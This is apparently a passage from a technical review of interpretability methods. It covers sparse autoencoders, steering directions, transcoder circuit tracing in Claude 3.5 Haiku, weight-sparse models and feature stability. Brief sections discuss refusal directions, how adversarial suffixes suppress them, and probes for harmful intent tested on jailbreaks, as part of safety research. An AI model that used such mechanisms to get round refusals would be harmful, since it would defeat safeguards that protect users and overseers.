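*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAE features with simpler directions on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each supervised method got 144 training examples per concept. The paper measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any rating is low.

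| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
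| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means beat SAE features at both tasks, but its lead in detection shrank when Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the SAE feature, which raised the SAE score from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a good feature for the concept, but the automatically written labels pointed to the wrong one. Detection also wasn't very demanding, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

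The principal-component method may have done badly because Wu and colleagues paired texts at random, whereas Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that are similar apart from the concept.

No simple direction steered well, and prompting worked much better. Part of the problem may be that GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the ones that did not. A difference of means would therefore also include differences between the two models' writing styles. ReFT-r1, which also learns a single direction but trains it to make the desired text more likely, scored more than twice as high as the simple directions.

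SAE features may also steer better than these scores indicate. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features, they come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and scored 0.615 in AxBench. But a researcher who uses labelled examples to pick one feature for a known concept is working top-down, using the dictionary as a list of candidates.

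Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection more broadly, using 113 datasets and mainly Gemma 2 9B. They used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, then checked whether adding SAE probes as candidates improved performance. With plenty of balanced data, they picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

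Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental correlations. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new inputs. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

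Results like these led the team to put less work into SAEs. The results are evidence against current SAE features as natural units, but they don't show that the probe's direction is one, because a direction can be very useful for detecting something without having a single role. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the probe combines many concepts.

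### A readable direction may not be one the model uses

The probe in AxBench matched the difference of means at detection but scored less than half as high at steering. Zou and colleagues found something similar with utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is. The direction from logistic regression predicted utility most accurately, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed the model's output.

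Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this more systematically in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a range of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each set, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ makes this variation irrelevant and gives the difference of means. They compared directions at the strength where each one disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more.

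For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the difference of means was closer to the best direction for steering than to the best direction for reading. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference of means, but for sentiment the two worked about equally well.

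The two studies differ on how well the difference of means detects a concept. It was among the best methods in AxBench, but it scored only 0.60–0.89 in Sadeghi and Becker's study, where the best probes scored 0.96–0.98. AxBench's concepts were often tied to particular words, which may have made them easier to detect.

Readings can also mislead about what a model represents. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers derived these directions from stories that never name the emotion, which is part of the evidence that they encode concepts rather than words. But a story about a desperate man still contains many words that tend to occur near "desperate". The paper reports that emotions can also be read from such stories by averaging fixed word vectors over the text. This doesn't affect the finding that steering along the directions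 changes what Claude does.

The best reply to this objection is to test the direction causally. Zou and colleagues recommend checking whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it does damage, and whether restoring it repairs the damage. A direction can do well on some of these tests and poorly on others. In the utility experiments, one direction worked well for both reading and steering, but removing it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction did well on both addition and removal, which makes it one of the better-supported examples.

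### Can a causal test mislead?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching a direction can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their explanation involves two directions at right angles. The disconnected direction has different values on two prompts, A and B, but doesn't affect later parts of the model. The dormant direction can change the output, but has the same value on both prompts.

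Write each activation as a pair of numbers, with the disconnected direction first. Let A be $(1, 0)$ and B be $(-1, 0)$, and take the mixed direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The reading along $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ for A and $-1/\sqrt2$ for B. Copying A's reading into B gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

The dormant direction now has a value of 1, which it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. A researcher would conclude that $v$ carries the information that distinguishes A from B, although the model's normal output doesn't depend on $v$.

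Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers because many directions in a layer's activations have no effect on its output.

It's debatable whether this counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues discuss another reading, in which the layer contains two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out. Patching one without the other would then reveal something real. They consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a circuit.

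The difference of means is less prone to this problem. In the example, A minus B is $(2, 0)$, which lies entirely along the disconnected direction. Adding it would leave the output unchanged, so the direction would correctly fail the test. The misleading direction arises when a researcher searches for any direction that has the desired effect. Arditi and colleagues also selected their direction by its effect, but from a limited list of differences of means. They also worked in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely. Adding a large enough multiple of a direction could still move activations to values that ordinary text never produces, so the steering strength a researcher needs also matters.

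Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2 small that seems to carry the position of a name faithfully. They could check it against the circuit Wang and colleagues had already found, which shows where the model uses this information. Researchers have no such circuit for most large models.

### One concept may have several directions

*Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, rather than the single direction in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind gives a different direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

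Different directions can have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose the model's decision to refuse depends only on a direction $k$, and two kinds of refusal have the directions $k + s_1$ and $k + s_2$, where $k$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are at right angles to each other and equally long. The cosine between the two refusal directions is only 0.5, but adding either one pushes the model equally far towards refusal. This fits the researchers' sparse autoencoder results, which showed a shared core of refusal features and further features, specific to each kind, that affect the style of the refusal.

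This matters little for controlling refusal, where one direction with a large shared component is enough, but more for understanding how the model represents refusal. The single direction did not show the distinction between the core and the style, which the researchers found using a dictionary of smaller units.

### Steering can fail on new inputs

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varies a lot between inputs, and that for some concepts unrelated biases explain much of the variation. Steering vectors often still worked when the prompts changed, but for several concepts even reasonable changes made them fail.

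An average can hide this kind of variation. Suppose half of the paired differences are $(1, 3)$ and the other half are $(1, -3)$. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, but its cosine with each paired difference is only 0.32, so none of them points in that direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that alignment among the individual differences helps predict whether steering will work, as does the separation between the two sets. A researcher can calculate both before steering, which partly answers the objection.

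The same steering can also have different effects depending on how consistently the model gives an answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" rose by 18–44 percentage points when the wrong answers varied across repeated samples, but by only 2–5 points when the model kept repeating the same one.

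Reading with these directions seems more reliable than steering with them. Smith and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on jailbreaks not seen in training. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one model to another using a map fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference of means kept 44–93% of its steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker caution that some of the loss in steering may come from the map.

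### Someone has to name the concept

A researcher who has never thought of a concept can't collect contrastive data for it. Zou and colleagues often work without labels, but the question in their template still names the concept. Persona vectors require only a written description of a trait, but someone still has to choose which traits to describe.

Automation can make the list of concepts very long. Wu and colleagues released sets of directions for 16,000 concepts, about as many as there are features in a typical SAE dictionary. But they took the concept names from the labels of SAE features, so the list came from a bottom-up method.

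This is acceptable for many purposes. A company that wants to detect harmful requests already knows what it's looking for, and none of the objections above is a reason for it to wait for a complete set of units. In that sense the methods avoided the unit problem, but the question they answer may be easier than the one circuit analysis is meant to answer.

The problem of missing units returns when a researcher asks how the model computes the direction and uses it. Arditi and colleagues began to answer this by showing that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request, suppress the spread of the refusal direction between token positions. A study like this can start from one direction, without a list of features. But a full explanation of the suppression would have to describe the parts of the model that write and read the direction, and the parts that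 the architecture provides are still heads and neurons.

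## Circuit tracing with different units

Researchers can learn new units from a model's activations and build circuits from those instead of from the parts that the architecture provides. This is the most direct test of the missing-units explanation, because if bad units caused the stall, better units should let circuit work progress again. But the test isolates the effect of the units only if nothing else changes, and most researchers who changed the units also changed how they measure the connections between them.

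### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of feature activities $f$, and uses the list to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\, f + b$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. Researchers train the autoencoder on a large sample of activations, without any concept labels, to minimise

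$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error penalises bad reconstructions, and the sum penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making $f$ smaller and the directions longer.

The three directions in two dimensions from the earlier toy model show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so the activities $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1.5, 1.5, 0.5)$ produce the same vector and have the same reconstruction error. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first list and $3.5\lambda$ for the second, so the first list, which has only two active features, has the lower total loss.

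The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the activity of every active feature. If a single feature has a true activity of $a$, an estimated activity of $f$ and a direction of length 1, the autoencoder minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that levels off as activity grows, so a strongly active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one.

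### How a transcoder makes connections computable

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Even with one dictionary for an MLP layer's input and another for its output, the connections through the layer would still depend on the input.

A transcoder avoids this by learning to imitate the layer. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$:

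$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat y = W_{dec}\, a + b_{dec}$$

The training loss is the same as before, except that it compares $\hat y$ with $y$ instead of a vector with its own reconstruction. If $\hat y$ approximates $y$ well enough, the transcoder can replace the MLP, and the analysis no longer needs to include the neurons.

Let feature $s$ in one layer write the direction $d_s$ to the residual stream, and let feature $t$ in a later layer read the direction $e_t$. At the same token, the direct connection between them is

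$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot d_s$$

$V_{st}$ is a fixed number computed from the weights. If $V_{st}$ is 0.5 and feature $s$ has an activity of 3, it adds 1.5 to the input of feature $t$. Feature $t$ sums these contributions and then applies its threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues found that two learned features can have a large connection even if they are never active together, because millions of features share the residual stream. Many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active together gave a more sensible ranking. But this hides inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as it. So single weights between learned features are still hard to interpret, partly as they are between neurons.

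### Circuits made of autoencoder features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) starts from the missing-units explanation. It describes earlier circuits as made of polysemantic parts that are difficult to interpret, and builds circuits from autoencoder features instead.

Marks and colleagues tested the value of these features with a classifier that had learned to rely on irrelevant cues. A person judged which of the classifier's features were irrelevant to the task, and removing them made the classifier generalise better. This is good evidence that people can understand at least some of the features well enough to act on them. The researchers also automated the search for circuits and produced thousands of them for behaviours that another algorithm had picked out.

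The circuits were large, however. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that explaining a behaviour this way takes thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. A circuit with that many parts is hard to understand even if each part is understandable.

Marks and colleagues used different units and a different attribution method from those used for the GPT-2 circuit. They scored features with integrated gradients, which estimates a part's effect by adding up gradients as its activation moves from one value to another. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* also changed both, combining autoencoders and transcoders in GPT-2 small to make the connections through MLPs, and through the part of attention that copies information, exactly linear.

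### Replacing the MLPs of a production model

In March 2025, Anthropic applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model at the time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. The Haiku transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token.

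Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with a 10-million-feature transcoder had the same top next token as the original about half the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This is impressive for an imitation of every MLP at once, but the agreement is too low for the replacement model to be accepted as an explanation of the original.

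Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement to each prompt. They run the original model and record, at every layer and token, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They add this difference back as a constant, which they call an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the denominators used for rescaling at their values in the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original. These adjustments guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

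With these quantities frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activity of the source times the weight of its connection to the target, including paths through the frozen attention heads.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges, rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $A$. The influence of one node on another through paths of any length is then

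$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose feature P supplies 60% of the input to Q, Q supplies 50% of the input to the answer, and P also supplies 10% of the answer's input directly. P's influence on the answer is then $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4$. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output.

One example of the trade-off comes from a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

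| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Graphs for longer prompts often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. The researchers then group similar features by hand and treat each group as one node.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas as the state and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

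In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

To check that the original model works this way, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group and left the Texas group largely unaffected. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". For places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the substituted features more strongly.

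The researchers named and grouped the features before running these tests, which makes it harder to fit their explanation to the results. But some of the agreement inside the model is automatic, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Changes in the model's answers are therefore better evidence than changes in its features.

Addition allows a more demanding check, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, one set of features in Haiku works on the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer. Intermediate features are active for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

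The need for such combinations follows from how features work. A feature's input before the threshold is a sum of one term for each number. Writing $g(x, y)$ for that input, we get

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Both terms on the left of the equation are then positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5, so it can't represent "the sum is 5" without an intermediate feature before it.

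When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92. They also report mislabelling features when they looked only at ordinary text, such as mistaking the feature for 6 plus 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. If features are mislabelled even in arithmetic, labels for vaguer concepts such as harmful requests are probably much less exact.

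The graphs can also reveal things nobody was looking for, as a bottom-up method should. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. Instead they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began, and changing those features changed how the line ended. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

### What the graphs leave out

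Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these cases, their accounts cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate depends on their judgement and choice of prompts, so it could be quite different for someone else's prompts.

Frozen attention is the most damaging omission. The graph includes the information a head moves between tokens, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give an example close to the Chinchilla study. They asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with three options, and traced its answer, "B". The main path in the graph ran through a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right. By hand, they found three features that seem to mark the correct option and showed that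 these matter, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. The method that worked on state capitals therefore left open much the same question as Lieberum and colleagues had two years earlier.

The graphs do worse on induction than older methods. If a prompt has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which researchers already knew from studying whole heads.

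Error nodes can hide just as much. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why the features for being unable to answer were inactive, and usually has to compare two prompts to find out.

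The replacement model may also produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the adjusted replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. A traced connection between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of connections.

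### Extending the method to attention

Transcoder features could in principle explain attention too. Leaving out rescaling, a head's match between two positions is a product of two sums over features, one for each position. Multiplying it out gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} a_s\, a_t \; d_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_t$$

where $s$ runs over the features at the position that attends, $t$ over those at the position it attends to, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Each term says how much one pair of features raises or lowers the match. With a hundred active features at each position, there are 10,000 terms for a single head and a single pair of tokens.

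Gao and colleagues report that Kamath and colleagues (2025) made progress with scores of this kind. The scores usually still spread over many heads, which Gao and colleagues attribute to superposition across heads, so the resulting attention circuits were rarely simple. The missing-units explanation seems to fit well here because the researchers used learned units for the MLPs but still relied on the architecture's own heads for attention. Learned attention units, such as those of He and colleagues, might help. Another approach, which Barez and colleagues include in their 2026 survey, is to train a model with sparse attention from the start.

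### Did the new units make the difference?

Circuit work on large models picked up again after the new units were introduced. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs of popular open-weights models. The website Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

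Besides changing the units, Anthropic also used a different attribution method from the GPT-2 study, froze attention, and explained single prompts rather than a whole task. Explaining why a model said "Austin" once is easier than explaining how it recalls capitals in general. The timing fits the missing-units explanation, but it fits several others just as well.

Ameisen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the units by building graphs from cross-layer transcoders, ordinary transcoders and raw neurons, and scoring them in the same way. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons. However, the researchers put the neurons at a disadvantage by setting all activations below a threshold to zero. They chose a threshold at which the remaining activity was about as easy to describe as the features in their smallest dictionaries. The comparison therefore shows that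 neurons capture less of the computation at a given level of interpretability, but not how well they do when all their activity is included.

Arora and colleagues tested neurons without this disadvantage on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each type of unit, they identified the highest-scoring units on 300 sentence pairs, then used 40 new pairs to check how many of those units they needed.

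The study changed the units and the attribution method separately. With integrated gradients used throughout, measuring neurons before the MLP's output reduced circuit size a hundredfold. Changing the units alone can therefore make a large difference, as we would expect from premise 1. But the better units were already part of the architecture, and researchers had been comparing autoencoder features with the worse ones.

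After this change, neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder features. To close the gap, Arora and colleagues switched to an attribution method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the model instead of ten. RelP treats each nonlinear step as linear for the given input. For example, newer MLPs multiply two signals, $u$ and $v$. Ordinary gradients give each signal a contribution of $uv$, which adds up to twice the actual output. RelP halves both contributions, so they add up to $uv$. RelP produced the nearly perfect circuit of about 200 neurons. It barely helped the autoencoder features, so this part of the improvement came from better attribution rather than better units.

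The result also held for circuits traced without paired sentences, and further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported it. But these experiments compared neurons with autoencoder features, not with transcoders, and the task is simple. The connections are also much less compact than the list of neurons. A circuit that kept over 80% of the model's performance needed about 100,000 edges between neurons, too many for a person to read.

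Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. The 23 neurons they picked by hand fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Steering each group changed the model's top answer as expected, except for the group about states in general. This agreement across models and units is striking, although the researchers knew which groups they hoped to find. Individual neurons fitted the groups less neatly. One in the Dallas group is described as mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group as responding to words ending in "un".

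This makes premise 2 weaker than its supporters usually assume, but doesn't refute it. If a natural unit only has to yield a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour, neurons did as well as learned features on this task. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error and need no training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. If each part also needs a clear description and a single role, learned features still seem better. RelP freezes attention weights too, so tracing with neurons doesn't help solve the attention problem.

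### Training a model to have readable parts

Gao and colleagues took the more radical approach of changing the model itself so that its neurons become better units. They trained weight-sparse models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

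Researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The search method was the same for both kinds of model, so it can't explain the difference. But circuit size was measured by counting connections, which favours sparse models to some extent. Ten neurons with the same ten possible inputs have 100 connections in a dense model and far fewer in a sparse one, even if the sparse model's neurons are no easier to understand.

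The best argument for these circuits is that people could fully describe some of them. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. This description explains both where the head attends and what it copies, which attribution graphs can't do.

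Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.05 both for a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens and for a flat list with one in 20. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it does, as do dense models of similar ability. Predicting this unexpected failure, even in other models, makes the description of the circuit much more convincing than if it only fit the examples used to write it.

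Some circuits are less tidy. For the bracket task, the researchers left 11 attention channels and 48 neurons out of their simplified account. In harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several parts that also do other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving ones can be interpreted individually, and that this is not true of dense models.

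These results support the idea that better units make circuit analysis easier, but all these models are small, so the results don't show that bad units caused the stall on large ones. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable models.

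They suggest using sparse models to study existing dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate its activations into those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on whether the dense model ended a line of code with a colon.

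## Whether a natural set of units exists

"Missing units" could mean that each model has a definite set of natural units that researchers haven't found yet, or that no such set exists and researchers could divide up a model's activity in many ways that are about equally good. In the first case, good enough methods should eventually end the stall. In the second, premise 1 requires something that bottom-up analysis can never have.

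The two readings make different predictions about sparse autoencoders. If the units exist and autoencoders are roughly the right tool, separate training runs should converge on the same features as dictionaries get larger and train for longer, and these features should stop changing once the dictionary has room for all of them. A failure to converge would be some evidence that the units don't exist, but it could also mean that autoencoders are the wrong tool.

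### Larger dictionaries add, split and merge features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. To test completeness, they stitched features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, mostly using GPT-2 small and dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error if it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the smaller dictionary already has the feature, adding it again increases the error. For example, if the correct activity is 3 and the smaller autoencoder already outputs 3, adding a copy gives 6 and a squared error of 9.

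Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 879 had a close match in the smallest and 657 did not. One of the unmatched features responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder's average error was 3.29 on text where this feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information entirely. This is compatible with a natural set of units existing or not, since a small dictionary can't hold everything in either case.

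Splitting is harder to reconcile with a definite set of units. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. It is unclear which dictionary has the right units.

Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six directions at right angles to each other. A six-feature dictionary can have one feature for each colour and shape, while a nine-feature dictionary could instead have one for each combination. If blue and square each have an activity of 1, the smaller dictionary represents a blue square with two activities of 1, and the larger one with a single activity of $\sqrt2$ along the combined direction. The reconstruction is the same, but the sparsity penalty falls from $2\lambda$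 to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the merged features even if the model keeps colour and shape separate.

To look for merged features in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few directions $m_k$ from a dictionary of 2,304:

$$d_{\text{Einstein}} \approx \sum_k c_k\, m_k$$

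For the feature that responds to Albert Einstein, the pieces were directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When the Einstein feature has activity $a$, it adds about $a\,c_k$ of each piece $k$ to the reconstruction. The model's later layers could read "German" from the activation even if the dictionary's own feature for Germany is inactive. Someone tracing why the model wrote "German" would find the Einstein feature and might not realise that only one piece of it mattered.

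The Einstein feature may be more than these pieces. Most of them would also fit Max Planck, another famous German scientist. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Perhaps the model has a genuine Einstein direction that overlaps with those for related concepts. But the pieces closely resemble features in ordinary autoencoders of a similar size, which suggests that they aren't just artefacts of the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

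Absorption is a related problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a dictionary with one feature for words starting with L and another for "lion". The autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by including the "starts with L" direction in the "lion" feature and leaving the general one off. The general feature then has an exception for "lion", so a circuit for spelling would look different for "lion" and "lemon", even though the model itself may treat "lion" like any other word that starts with L.

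### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose tested whether autoencoders learn a unique set of features by training them on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of two runs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

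In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between training runs. The figure was 42% for an autoencoder with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, as we would expect if the runs were converging on real units, but increasing the number of features reduced it.

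Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, with more encouraging results. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Most of the stable features disappeared when the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stable features seem to reflect something the model has learned. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that more stable features tend to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder.

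More training probably won't make the unstable features disappear, since their share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. A different type of autoencoder almost eliminated them, but at similar sparsity it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the original type.

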